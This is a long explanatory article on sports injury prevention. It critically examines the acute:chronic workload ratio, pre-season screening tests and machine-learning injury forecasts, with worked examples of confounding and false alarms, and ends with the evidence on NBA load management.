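*Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part I* (2020) goes further and describes the current ability to control injury risk by manipulating load as an illusion. One trial of one way of planning load is weak support for so broad a claim, although there is little evidence against it. *Sure Steps*, a systematic review of injury prevention in basketball, found no intervention studies in which controlling load had reduced injuries.

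### What the pooled studies show

Observational research still finds an association between the ratio and injury. *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, published in August 2026, pooled 16 studies with 797 athletes and found that a higher ratio went with more injuries, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.35 (interval 0.16 to 0.54). Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so the ratio before an injury was about a third of a standard deviation higher than usual. If the ratio is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that corresponds to a c-statistic of about 0.60. This conversion is rough, because the researchers had already converted odds ratios and risk ratios into *g*, but the result is close to the 0.574 from Serie A.

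The results behind the average also differ widely. The researchers report an *I*² of 95.8 percent, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their variance estimates imply that the true association has a standard deviation of about 0.42 across analyses. If the true values follow a normal distribution around 0.35, about one in five is below zero, meaning that a higher ratio goes with fewer injuries in those settings.

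The results by type of injury are odder still:

| Type of injury | Pooled *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contact | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Contact | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Time-loss | 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.37 |

The theory behind the ratio is that tissue gets injured when it hasn't had time to adapt. This explains a hamstring tear in a sprint much better than a shoulder injury caused by an opponent landing on it, yet the ratio's association with both kinds of injury is equally strong. Tired players may be worse at avoiding collisions, but a simpler explanation is that players who play more matches in a week have both higher loads and more collisions.

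For time-loss injuries, which keep players out of training or matches, there is no association. The researchers suggest that this category mixes injuries with different causes, which dilutes the link. This explanation fits poorly with their own numbers, because contact and non-contact injuries are each at about 0.55, so a mixture of the two should also be at about 0.55. More likely, the categories come from different sets of studies that differ in other ways.

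Some of the disagreement also comes from analysts' choices. For his doctoral thesis, *Training load and health problems in football* (2021), Dalen-Lorentsen analysed the same data on Norwegian youth footballers in 108 ways, varying the method of calculation. The ratio was significantly associated with health problems in 24 of the analyses (22 percent), and he found no pattern to the choices that produced a significant result. Chance alone would give about five in 108, but the analyses share the same players, so one quirk in the data can affect many of them. A researcher who ran only a few of these analyses could in good faith have reported either an association or none.

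### Sore players and busy calendars

Some of the association may come from reverse causation, where the injury affects the ratio. Suppose a player who normally trains at 1,000 units a week feels a hamstring tighten and cuts down to 600. The coupled ratio falls to 600 / 900 = 0.67. If the muscle tears a few days later, the records show a low ratio before an injury. Now suppose the player rests the leg, trains at 400 units for three weeks and then returns to 1,000. The ratio jumps to 1,000 / 550 = 1.82, and if the half-healed muscle tears, the records show a dangerous spike. In both cases the hamstring problem began before the ratio changed.

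Suarez-Arrones, De Alba and colleagues (2020) recorded something like the second case in *Player Monitoring in Professional Soccer*. Two of their 15 players had sharp rises in their distance ratios when they rejoined full training after meniscus surgery and a groin injury. Neither got hurt again during the study, but a high ratio in such players partly reflects their medical history. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by discarding the loads from just before an injury. The 2026 meta-analysis found that some dropped three days and others seven, but a sore tendon can change how someone trains for much longer.

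The yearly training schedule also distorts the link between the workload ratio and injury. Bornn, Ward and Norman showed this in *Training Schedule Confounds the Relationship between Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio and Injury* by combining training data from two sports with Monte Carlo methods (repeated random simulations). The ratio tends to be high when players return from a break and training builds up. If injuries are also more common at that time of year for any other reason, the ratio will seem to predict them.

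A hypothetical squad of 100 players shows how this works. Each player has a 6 percent chance of injury per week during the ten-week preseason and a 3 percent chance per week during the 30-week season. Within each period, the ratio has no effect on injury.

| Period | Player-weeks with a high ratio | Injuries | Player-weeks with a lower ratio | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preseason | 500 | 30 | 500 | 30 |
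| Season | 300 | 9 | 2,700 | 81 |
| Whole year | 800 | 39 (4.9%) | 3,200 | 111 (3.5%) |

Over the whole year, injuries are 40 percent more common in weeks with a high ratio, entirely because more of those weeks fall in preseason. An analyst can correct for this by comparing weeks within the same period, if the records are good enough. A randomized trial doesn't need this correction, because both groups of teams play through the same calendar.

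### Runners and the single long run

The largest study of the question followed recreational runners, whom the meta-analysis did not cover. *How much running is too much?* (Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues, 2025) tracked 5,205 adults for 18 months through their Garmin watches, which recorded 588,071 runs. Of these runners, 1,820 (35 percent) reported an injury. The researchers compared each run with the runner's longest run of the past 30 days, using runs that were shorter or up to 10 percent longer as the baseline.

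| Length of the run compared with the longest in the past 30 days | Rate of overuse injury relative to baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% longer | 1.64 | 1.31 to 2.05 |
| 30 to 100% longer | 1.52 | 1.16 to 2.00 |
| More than 100% longer | 2.28 | 1.50 to 3.48 |

These figures are relative. According to Physiotutors' *Running Injury Prevention* (2025), 72 percent of the injuries were overuse injuries, which works out to about 2.2 per 1,000 runs. If the baseline rate is close to that, a run more than twice as long as any in the past month leads to an overuse injury about once in 200 times.

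The researchers also tested the uncoupled workload ratio and the change in distance from one week to the next. The weekly change showed no relationship with injury. Injury rates were lower at higher workload ratios, the reverse of what was expected. Two of the researchers were more cautious in a post for clinicians, BMJ's *How much running is too much?*, describing "no clear association". Nakaoka, studying another group of runners, also found the lowest risk at the highest ratios. In a Dutch cohort of 461 runners, however, a higher ratio based on running time was associated with slightly more injuries, according to Marathon Handbook's *Can Your “Training Stress Score” Predict Running Injuries?*. The evidence for this was weaker once the researchers left out runners who were already injured at the start.

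High ratios among experienced runners may often reflect a return to normal distance after lighter weeks, so they are not good evidence that sudden increases protect runners. A runner who blogs as Running with Rock gives an example from his own training log in *How Much Running Is Too Much?* He had run 70, 60, 75, 55 and 42 miles in successive weeks, the last two low because of a vacation, and planned 75 for the next. That gives an uncoupled ratio of 75 / 57.3 = 1.31, although 75 miles was a normal week for him. Reverse causation would also make high ratios look protective, since a runner with a sore shin cuts down before reporting an injury.

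Fit people are also more likely to train hard. In the same Garmin project, *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics* covered 7,391 runners and counted injuries per 1,000 km. Those who ran seven times a week had among the fewest, 47 percentage points below the comparison group. People who get injured easily don't keep running seven times a week for long, so this result is not a reason to advise beginners to run every day.

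The finding about single long runs deserves the same suspicion, even though it agrees with common sense. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, running experience and previous problems, but they measured only distance and not how hard anyone ran. Someone whose longest run in the past month was 32 km and who then races a marathon has gone 32 percent further, and has probably also run harder than in any training session. An observational study can't separate the effects of the extra distance and the extra effort, and it can't show that runners who kept to a 10 percent limit would get hurt less. The researchers also linked each injury to the most recent run. If a long run on Sunday does the damage and the pain starts on Tuesday's short run, the injury is attributed to the short run, which would make long runs look safer than they are.

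The ratio is already in sports watches. In Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*, lead researcher Rasmus Nielsen said that millions of runners follow an algorithm that "cannot predict injury risk at all". His team plans to release a new one for free, and he imagines watches that show a red light when a run gets too long. His criticism of the old algorithm seems fair, at least for runners and weekly distance. But a warning light based on one exploratory cohort would repeat the mistake made with the ratio, which was put into dashboards because of an observed association, years before anybody ran a trial. The university's announcement also states that risk rises with increases of as little as 1 percent, but the paper reports a 19 percent higher injury rate for increases of 1 to 10 percent, which was not statistically significant.

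### Obeying the ratio while the load grows sixfold

The ratio also can't show how much total training is too much, because it only compares this week with recent weeks. In the following hypothetical example, a player trains at a steady 1,500 units a week, close to the median of 1,470 in the Norwegian ratio teams, and then increases the load by 20 percent every week. The last column assumes that every session feels like a 6 out of 10.

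| Weeks of growth | Weekly load | Coupled ratio | Hours of training a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 1.14 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2,160 | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2,592 | 1.29 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3,732 | 1.29 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 9,288 | 1.29 | 25.8 |

From the third week on, each of the three earlier weeks is a fixed fraction of the current one, and the load itself cancels out:

coupled ratio = 4 / (1 + 1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + 1/1.2³) = 4 / 3.106 = 1.29

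The player stays inside the sweet spot of 0.8 to 1.3 while the weekly load grows 6.2-fold. This plan satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose, which was to stop load from increasing faster than the body can adapt. The limit of 1.5 in the Norwegian trial is looser and permits growth of about 36 percent every week, which multiplies the load about 22 times in ten weeks. The limit on single runs has a similar gap, because a runner who goes 10 percent further every day never breaks it and gets from 10 km to 19.5 km in a week.

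No sensible coach would use the sixfold plan, but a computer programmed to maximize training might produce it. In *Optimizing Preseason Training Loads in Australian Football*, Carey, Crow and colleagues wrote software that searches for the preseason plan with the most total training, or the best predicted performance, within limits on the ratio. They also limited cumulative load, which rules out the sixfold plan. *Optimising training loads using Solver in Excel* adapts the idea to a spreadsheet in which coaches can raise the permitted ratio, to 1.7 for example, and perhaps fit in another 10 km over the preseason. Used this way, the ratio becomes an allowance to use up instead of a warning, so athletes' protection has to come from the absolute limit on load.

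There is no sign that the Norwegian coaches exploited the gap. Their players reported about as many health problems as the other players in the trial, so the trial showed no benefit from planning by the ratio, but it did not show harm either. The documented drawback was the time required. Half of the coaches who answered the follow-up survey had spent more than 30 minutes a week on the programme.

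## Predicting injuries with screening tests and machine learning

The workload ratio is a single number, so a natural response to its failure is to measure more. Many clubs test players' strength and movement before the season. Over the past decade, researchers have also fed GPS records, test results and injury histories into machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past data. Both approaches aim to predict which players will get hurt, early enough for staff to intervene.

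A forecast has to pass three steps before it deserves that use.

1. **Association.** Among athletes followed over time, those with a worse result get hurt more often.
2. **Accuracy on new athletes.** Researchers fix the test and its cut-off in advance, apply them to different athletes, and count how many injured and uninjured athletes the test sorts correctly.
3. **Benefit.** In a randomized trial, giving extra prevention only to athletes with a bad result works better than giving it to everybody.

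Roald Bahr, who chairs the Oslo Sports Trauma Research Center, set out these steps in 2016. He found no screening test for sports injuries that had passed the second step, and no trial that supported the third. A British Journal of Sports Medicine podcast used his conclusion as its title, *Screening for Injury doesn’t work and probably never will* (2017). Many studies stop at association. In *Modeling the Risk of Team Sport Injuries*, Ruddy, Cormack and colleagues (2019) warn that people who misunderstand the statistics can draw wrong conclusions and make bad decisions.

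### A jump test for knee injuries

Bahr's main example is a test to predict tears of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which helps stabilize the knee. In 2005 Timothy Hewett and colleagues had 205 young female athletes land from a drop and jump straight up, and measured the turning force that pushed the knee inward on landing. The nine athletes who later tore an ACL tended to have higher values.

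The measurement is a continuous number, so someone has to choose the value above which an athlete counts as high risk. Sensitivity is the share of injured athletes whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of uninjured athletes whom it leaves alone. Bahr compared three cut-offs, and his percentages translate into roughly these counts:

| Cut-off | Injured athletes flagged (of 9) | Uninjured athletes flagged (of 196) |
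|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 14 |
| Best fit | 7 | 53 |
| Loose | 8 | 59 |

At the best-fitting cut-off, about one in eight flagged players is later injured. (Bahr gives a range of 7 to 14 percent for the three cut-offs, but his sensitivities and specificities imply 12 to 22 percent.) Moving the cut-off reduces missed injuries only by adding false alarms, or the reverse, because the scores of injured and uninjured players overlap. Bahr thinks this overlap is normal because athletes at one level resemble each other in strength, balance and flexibility. Their scores usually form a single bell curve, with injured players spread across most of it. Breast cancer screening is different because the scan is used to detect a tumour that is either there or not.

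The 2005 result also came from the same athletes used to set the cut-off. Tron Krosshaug and colleagues repeated the test on more than 700 elite female footballers and handball players, 42 of whom tore an ACL without contact. This time the inward force was not associated with injury, so the test failed even the first step. How far the knee moved inward differed between injured and uninjured players, but by only 5 millimetres on average and only when the analysis included players with an earlier ACL injury. The c-statistic for this measure was 0.60.

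A much larger association can still predict injuries poorly. In one season of Icelandic football, players who had strained a hamstring before had 7.4 times the odds of straining one again, the highest odds ratio anyone had reported for this risk factor. Of the 74 players with a previous strain, 10 had a new one. But 9 of the season's 19 strains were in players without a previous one, so a club that protected only players with a previous strain would have missed almost half the injuries.

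The Nordic curl, in which a kneeling player slowly lowers the body forward, is an effective exercise for preventing hamstring strains. In a randomized trial, it cut new strains by 59 percent in players with no previous strain and by 86 percent in players who had had one. Based on these results, 25 players with no previous strain would have to do the exercise to prevent one injury, compared with 3 players who had had one. Bahr advises giving it to the whole team because it is easy and has no side effects when players do it correctly. Injury history could still help a physiotherapist decide whom to supervise most closely.

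In a 2016 letter, Hewett complained that Bahr had praised screening in earlier publications and had written in 2005 that the inward force predicted ACL injury. This shows that Bahr changed his mind, which seems reasonable after a study with more than four times as many injuries. *Do not throw the baby out with the bathwater*, a 2018 editorial, makes a better case. It accepts that all athletes should get effective prevention, but argues that screening can find meaningful risk factors and still matter to an individual. For example, a player who has had a knee reconstruction is at higher risk than her teammates, even if most of the team's ligament tears happen to them.

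Hughes, Sergeant and colleagues were more hopeful in *Periodic Health Examination and Injury Prediction in Professional Football (Soccer)* (2018). Hughes, who worked at Manchester United, and his group later built a model to predict muscle injuries from preseason screening, but they validated it only internally, on the players whose data they had used to build it (*The Value of Preseason Screening for Injury Prediction*, 2020).

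### Why most warnings are wrong

Injuries are rare in any given week, which limits even a fairly good test. In the Serie A data, an injury followed 3.6 percent of player-weeks. Take 1,000 player-weeks and a test with 70 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity:

- 36 weeks lead to an injury, and the test flags 0.7 × 36 = 25 of them.
- 964 weeks don't, and the test wrongly flags 0.3 × 964 = 289 of them.
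- Of the 314 warnings, 25 are right, which is 8 percent.

A flagged player is therefore at more than twice the average risk but still has a 92 percent chance of avoiding injury that week. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 97.4 percent for half the warnings to be correct.

The example is generous to screening. If injured and uninjured players have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a test that is 70 percent sensitive and 70 percent specific has a c-statistic of 0.77. The same assumption shows what other c-statistics would mean for a club that sets the cut-off to make sensitivity and specificity equal:

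| C-statistic | Sensitivity and specificity | Correct warnings per 1,000 player-weeks | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 54% | 20 | 441 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 21 | 413 | 5% |
| 0.77 | 70% | 25 | 289 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 32 | 118 | 21% |

Researchers found the value of 0.56 for hamstring strength in 614 professional footballers, 190 of whom strained a hamstring over four seasons. Warnings in practice can be about as weak as the arithmetic suggests. In *Is the Relationship between Acute and Chronic Workload a Valid Predictive Injury*, Carbone, Sampietro and colleagues (2022) followed 35 players at an Argentine first-division club and estimated a 7 percent chance of injury for players in the top quarter of the workload ratio.

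Suppose a coach rests every flagged player for a week. In a squad of 25, about eight players would sit out every week. Even if rest always prevented the injury, the club would give up 314 player-weeks to avoid 25 injuries, or 12.5 weeks of rest for each one. In *Effective injury forecasting in soccer with GPS training data and machine learning*, a study of an Italian football club by Rossi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2018), 23 injuries caused 139 days of absence, about six days each. With injuries that short, players would miss far more football through rest than through injury. Rest would reduce total absence only if the average injury lasted longer than 12 weeks. An ACL tear keeps a player out longer than that, but it is much rarer, so a far smaller share of the warnings would be correct. Rest also lowers fitness, and the jump in a player's workload ratio on returning to normal training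 could set off a new warning.

### Rossi's forecaster

Machine learning might do better by combining many weak signals. Rossi and colleagues tested this on 26 players at one club between January and May 2014, with data on 931 individual training sessions and 23 non-contact injuries. They built 55 variables from GPS data, injury history and personal details, including workload ratios for 12 GPS measures. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a player would get hurt in the next session or match.

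The decision tree predicted 80 percent of the injuries, and 50 percent of its warnings were correct. Less than 4 percent of the warnings based on workload ratios alone were correct. A later modelling study, *Predicting noncontact injuries of professional football players using machine learning*, calls the decision-tree study the most influential work in the area.

The reported results are inconsistent, however. The tree correctly cleared 87 percent of the uninjured sessions and wrongly flagged the other 13 percent. Because injuries made up only 2.4 percent of the records, about 13 percent of the warnings should have been right, rather than the reported 50 percent. The four published rates for the tree agree only if about 14 percent of the test records were injuries. Rossi and colleagues write that they added artificial injuries only to the training records, so the cause of the mismatch is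 unclear.

Their simulation of a real season is more convincing. They retrained the tree every week on the data collected so far and used it to predict the following week's injuries. From the sixth week on, it caught 9 of 14 injuries, and 56 percent of its warnings were right, which implies about seven false alarms. That would be useful if the result were reliable, but with only 14 injuries, the 95 percent interval for the share caught runs from about 39 to 84 percent.

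The finished tree used three of the 55 variables. Previous injury had by far the most weight, followed by recent high-speed running and how little the daily distance varied. Every injury scenario the researchers took from the tree began with a previous injury, which a physiotherapist would already know about. The researchers estimated that the club could have cut its injury costs by 77 percent by stopping flagged players. That estimate assumes that stopping a player prevents the injury, and it leaves out the cost of unnecessary rest.

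### What the reviews found

Garrett Bullock and colleagues reviewed prediction models for sports injuries in 2022 and judged 98 percent of them to be at high risk of bias, according to Lima, Collings and colleagues (2026) in *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers*. Bullock has also criticized "black box" models, which are too complex to follow or come from companies that keep the formula secret. If outsiders can't run a model on their own athletes, they can't put it through the second step, however good its advertised accuracy.

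Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning approaches to injury risk prediction in sport*, reviewed 38 studies published up to May 2023. The studies had a median of 122 athletes and 57 injuries. Reported c-statistics ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, and a third of the studies that reported one had a value below 0.70. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, outperformed the machine-learning models in 4 of the 12 studies that tried it.

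The highest scores came from tasks of doubtful use. The model that reached 0.95 predicted shin pain in 99 military trainees who were running on their own during the pandemic, so nobody could track their load accurately. Another, at 0.948, predicted whether an ice hockey player would have any injury or illness in the next season, which gives a team doctor little to act on. Leckey's team also suspects that many researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results. In one study, the hypothesis was 90 percent accuracy and sensitivity, and the reported result was exactly 90 percent for both.

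### Leakage, rare injuries and small samples

Leakage happens when information from the test records gets into a model's training. A player's four-week average load on Wednesday shares 27 of its 28 days with Tuesday's. If a random split puts Tuesday in the training set and Wednesday in the test set, the model is tested on a record nearly identical to one it trained on. The 2026 review *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Sports Injuries* reports that testing on overlapping periods inflates accuracy by 8 to 12 percent compared with testing on later seasons.

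*Prediction of football injuries using GPS-based data in Iranian professional football players* (Saberisani, Barati and colleagues, 2025) split one team's player-weeks at random into training and test records. Its list of decision-tree variables includes a code for each player and the squad's average workload ratio, which is the same for every player in a given week. A tree with those inputs can learn which players got hurt often and in which weeks injuries clustered. This would help on the test records but not at another club.

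The rarity of injuries also causes class imbalance, which means a model can be right most of the time by never predicting an injury. Piłka, Grzelak and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Injuries in Football Based on Data Collected from GPS-Based Wearable Sensors*, tested a model on 371 records from the Polish club Lech Poznań, 31 of them with injuries. They report 90.0 percent accuracy, 92.0 percent precision (the share of warnings that are right) and 97.6 percent recall (another word for sensitivity).

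These figures fit together if the class being scored was "no injury". In that case, the model correctly classified 332 of the 340 uninjured records but detected only two of the 31 injuries. A model that never predicted an injury would have been 91.6 percent accurate. The figures can't all describe the detection of injuries, because a model that caught 97.6 percent of the injuries with 92 percent of its warnings right would be about 99 percent accurate on those records. Leckey and colleagues list a combined precision and recall score of 94.4 percent among the strongest results in their review, which matches the figure in Piłka's abstract.

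Fifteen of the 38 studies in Leckey's review dealt with class imbalance by oversampling injuries, mostly by creating artificial ones that resemble the real ones. This can help a model learn, but the artificial cases may be so similar to the originals that it learns patterns specific to a few players. If researchers oversample before they split the data, versions of the same injury also end up in both the training and test sets. A 2025 study, *Advanced feature engineering in Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio (ACWR) calculation for injury forecasting*, instead kept only the records from the day before a match, which evens out the classes but leaves out the prediction of injuries in training. With either method, precision measured on a rebalanced test set is of little use to a club, where injuries are still rare.

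Small samples make these results less certain. Most of the percentages in the Iranian study are consistent with a test set of 113 player-weeks with eight injuries, in which case catching one more injury would have raised the sensitivity by 12.5 points. Large record counts can hide how few players or injuries a study includes. *Prioritizing next-day readiness decline in elite female soccer*, a 2026 study, notes that its 14,428 athlete-days came from 50 players on two teams and don't count as separate participants. Rossi's team repeated its main test 10,000 times, but every repetition reshuffled the same 23 injuries.

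### Models tested on new players

External validation, which means testing a finished model on athletes whose data weren't used to build it, is still rare. *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence* (Tsenos, Kokkotis and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that applied machine learning to data from wearables and similar monitoring systems. Only three used a prospective design or tested on a later period. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Muscle Injury Risk in Professional Football* (Martins, Sarmento and colleagues, 2025) had four seasons of data on 96 players at a Portuguese club, but still tested by ten-fold cross-validation on the same records.

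Lima and colleagues carried out an external validation of their model for predicting non-contact ACL tears in women who play football or Australian football. The original model, built on players tested between 2019 and 2021, had a c-statistic of 0.78 and used three predictors: a previous ACL tear, peak force in a jump, and how far the knee dropped inward during hops. They then tested 320 new players before the 2023/24 season and followed them for 18 months, during which ten tore an ACL.

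| | Original players | New players |
|---|---|---|
| ACL tears | 15 of 322 | 10 of 320 |
| C-statistic (95% interval) | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.90) | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.82) |
| Odds ratio for a previous ACL tear (95% interval) | 8.44 (2.58 to 27.63) | 0.87 (0.11 to 7.1) |

The interval for the new players includes 0.5, so the model may have been no better than guessing. Previous injury, the strongest predictor in the original group, had no visible effect in the new one, but only one of the ten cases was a previously injured player, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion. The forecasts were also badly calibrated, so predicted risks didn't match how often injuries happened. On average, the predicted odds were about twice as high as they should have been. The test was also fairly easy, because the same research group measured similar players in the same country.

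The researchers then combined both groups and added hip strength and sideways trunk lean to the model. The c-statistic, corrected for testing the model on the data used to build it, was 0.72 (0.61 to 0.82). But the predictions for individuals were unstable: a player with a predicted risk of 10 percent could have a true risk anywhere from 5 to 70 percent. Lima and colleagues conclude that the model may help identify groups at higher risk but isn't ready for use with individual players. The updated model has not been tested on a new group.

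Other recent studies with separate test data got similar results. *Hamstring Strain Injury Risk in Soccer* (2025) reports a test c-statistic of 0.68 (0.52 to 0.84). *Machine learning applications in sport*, a 2026 review, describes a model for 88 professional footballers that reached 0.61 and did about as well on data held back for testing. These models give some information about injury, but less than the 70 percent test in the worked example.

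### When staff act on the forecast

Even a good injury model is hard to check after a season in which the club acted on its warnings. If staff ignored the warnings, they could compare the forecasts with the injuries that followed. But if they rest the flagged players and this prevents injuries, the correct warnings look like false alarms. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

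With the numbers from the earlier example, 314 flagged and 686 unflagged player-weeks, the club's records would look like this:

| Share of flagged injuries that rest prevents | Injuries among the flagged | Injury rate, flagged | Injury rate, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 10 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 1.6% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. It looks good when rest does nothing, even though the warnings helped nobody. It looks no better than chance when rest prevents 80 percent of the injuries, even though the warnings prevented 20 injuries. A useless model and a lucky season could produce the same records. If the club retrains the model on those records, the new version will learn that the old warning signs are harmless and stop flagging players who show them, and the injuries may come back.

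An injury forecast can also look right partly because staff acted on it. Many studies count time-loss injuries, so if staff examine a flagged player, find a slight strain and hold the player out for two days, the strain counts as an injury even though the player might otherwise have trained through it.

Something like this may have affected Lima's results. The researchers suggest that changes in injury prevention and staffing between the two groups could explain why the predictors behaved differently. Their data can't show whether that happened, and lower injury rates or chance would also explain the drop.

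A club can avoid the problem by hiding the model's forecasts from staff until the season ends. This shows whether the forecasts are accurate but not whether they help prevent injuries. To learn that, the club would have to show staff a random half of the warnings and compare injuries between players whose warnings were shown and players whose warnings were hidden. Some doctors would object to hiding warnings, and the objection would be strong if acting on warnings were known to work, but nobody has shown that yet.

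### Warnings as a reason to examine a player

The best case for prediction is using it to choose which players to examine, a more modest response than resting them. In the worked example, the flagged player-weeks are 31 percent of the total but contain 70 percent of the injuries. If each warning leads to a ten-minute conversation and examination, a physiotherapist with 25 players would spend about 80 minutes a week on them. The physiotherapist would do twelve or thirteen checks for each player who is about to get hurt, which seems reasonable if the examination can find something to treat.

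A warning's usefulness depends on the action it triggers. Lima and colleagues recommend judging models by net benefit, which weighs the injuries caught against the false alarms and compares the result with treating everyone or no one. If flagged players have an 8 percent risk of injury and unflagged players 1.6 percent, the warning should change only decisions about actions that become worthwhile at a risk between those two figures. Nordic curls are worth doing even at 1.6 percent, so everyone should do them. A week of rest makes sense only at a risk well above 8 percent, so a warning isn't enough to justify it. A short examination may be worth doing only for flagged players.

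Medical checks of 558 professional footballers found that most had at least one current health problem and about a third had a muscle or joint condition that needed follow-up. Tsenos and colleagues report that, in American football, players' soreness and recovery ratings and previous injuries predicted injury better than many GPS measures. Asking players how they feel is inexpensive, but their answers become less reliable if they think admitting soreness will keep them out of a match.

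Models may also supplement a clinician's judgment. In a Croatian study of 84 muscle injuries summarized in *Performance and healthcare analysis in elite sports teams using artificial intelligence*, every model improved when it received the expert's prediction as an input. The best one explained 72 percent of the variation in the outcome, compared with 62 percent for the expert alone. That study dealt with injuries that had already happened, which is an easier problem than predicting them. A trial in which warnings only prompt an examination would directly test whether models add to clinicians' judgment. It would also need to count injuries among unflagged players, since staff may look less closely at them.

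## Resting basketball players to prevent injury

For more than a decade, teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the leading North American league, have rested healthy stars for some regular-season games without waiting for an injury model to flag them. They do this, a practice known as load management, on the theory that fatigue builds up over a season and leads to injury. Each team plays 82 games between October and April, sometimes on consecutive nights. Coaches who rest stars during the season hope to have them healthy for the playoffs, when the best teams compete for the title.

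The proxy is the number of games or minutes the star plays, which the coach directly controls and tries to limit. The target is a fit player in the playoffs, a title and, for the player himself, a longer career. Much of the harm from resting him falls on fans and broadcasters, who have paid to see him.

In 2012 the San Antonio Spurs left four of their best players out of a nationally televised game in Miami, their only visit there that season, and the league fined the team $250,000 (Pradhan and Miller, 2022, *Does rest breed rust?*). Coach Gregg Popovich kept resting his veterans and said in 2017 that the approach had "added years to people" (CBS Sports, *What the NBA's load-management report didn't say about rest and injuries*). The best-known success came in 2018-19, when Kawhi Leonard missed 22 games for the Toronto Raptors, never played on consecutive nights and led the team to its first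 title (Black Enterprise). Such stories are weak evidence, since Leonard might have stayed fit anyway, and the Spurs lost the 2013 final to Miami despite resting players.

### The league's study of ten seasons

In January 2024 the NBA sent its teams a 57-page report on whether rest prevents injuries. The league had commissioned it from IQVIA, a research company whose epidemiologists study the league's injuries. According to Bleacher Report, it covers the seasons from 2013-14 to 2022-23. Andres's *New NBA Study Reveals No Correlation Between Load Management and Injury Prevention* gives the number of players as about 150 per season.

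The epidemiologists found no link between injury and how often a player took part in games, how crowded the schedule was, or how much he had played in the NBA overall. Players who had missed games for rest were no less likely to get hurt later in the season, even after the analysts adjusted for age, injury history and minutes played. Injuries also did not rise during crowded stretches or on the second night of back-to-back games.

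Christina Mack, IQVIA's chief scientific officer, who led the study, told reporters, "We're not saying it's better or worse." David Weiss, a league vice president, added that the league had no evidence that load management fails. The study did not cover career length, and the league had no consistent data on what players did in practice. Team medical staff also doubted the injury records, which one general manager called "Garbage in, garbage out" in a 2024 Yahoo Sports article. For example, the Memphis Grizzlies released Mario Chalmers the day after he tore his Achilles tendon in 2016, so he would count as having missed no games through injury.

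The league had a commercial interest in the study's result. Its nine-year, $24 billion television deal was due to expire in 2025, and games are harder to sell when stars are absent. Commissioner Adam Silver had praised teams' "sophisticated" management of minutes in 2015, but in September 2023 the team owners approved stricter rules against resting stars. Manila Bulletin's *NBA owners toughen rules on resting star players* described the rules as a boost for broadcasters before the next negotiations. A league executive cited the study in public that October, about three months before teams could read it. None of this makes the analysis wrong, and Mack and Weiss described it more carefully than many headlines did. Team medical staff also have an interest, because resting players is part of their job.

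### How a real benefit could stay hidden

Coaches tend to rest players who are older, have a bad knee or have looked slow recently, which biases comparisons between rested and unrested players. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. It can make an effective drug look useless if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients.

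Suppose 50 of 150 players are fragile and have a 20 percent chance of a serious injury if they play every game. The other 100 have a 10 percent chance. Teams rest only the fragile players, which halves their risk.

| Group | Players | Injuries if nobody rests | Injuries recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, rested | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| Sturdy, not rested | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |

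Rest has prevented five injuries, but the two groups have the same injury rate, so an analyst would find no association between rest and injury. If rest had prevented only two of the ten injuries, the rested players would have an injury rate of 16 percent and rest would look harmful.

Adjusting for age, injury history and minutes removes part of this bias. But two players who match on all three may differ in how their legs feel that morning, which is often why one of them sits out. In 2015 the Golden State Warriors decided whom to rest partly from wearable sensors, arena cameras and daily questionnaires, and the league's analysts did not adjust for any of this data. Adjusting for minutes would also remove some of the effect the analysts were looking for if rest protects players by reducing their minutes.

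Penalties for resting players make the records less accurate because, as Pradhan and Miller point out, a team can avoid trouble by listing a healthy star as sore. Each rest day disguised this way is missing from the rest data and may be counted as an injury. In their data, declared rest days fell from 42 in 2016-17 to 13 in 2017-18, the first season of the league's original policy on resting players, and then rose to 154 by 2020-21. The league also spread out its schedule in 2017-18, so some of the drop was probably real.

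The bias could instead make rest look more protective than it is, if clubs with better medical care also rest their players more. So the IQVIA result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or even some harm. It still counts against the strongest claims for rest, because a very large benefit would probably have shown up despite the bias.

### Days off and playoff form

Comparing players by their days off between games is somewhat cleaner, because the league sets the schedule before the season, regardless of who has a sore knee. In *It's a hard-knock life* (2018), Lewis analysed 627 players and 1,663 injuries over three seasons. Each extra day of rest before a game was associated with 16 percent lower odds of injury, and every 96 minutes played with 3 percent higher odds. Injuries occurred in roughly 2.3 percent of player-games, so one extra day of rest would prevent about one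 injury per 280 player-games. However, Lewis counted any game that a player missed or left because of injury, so an extra day could also lower the count by giving a sprained ankle time to heal before anyone has to report it.

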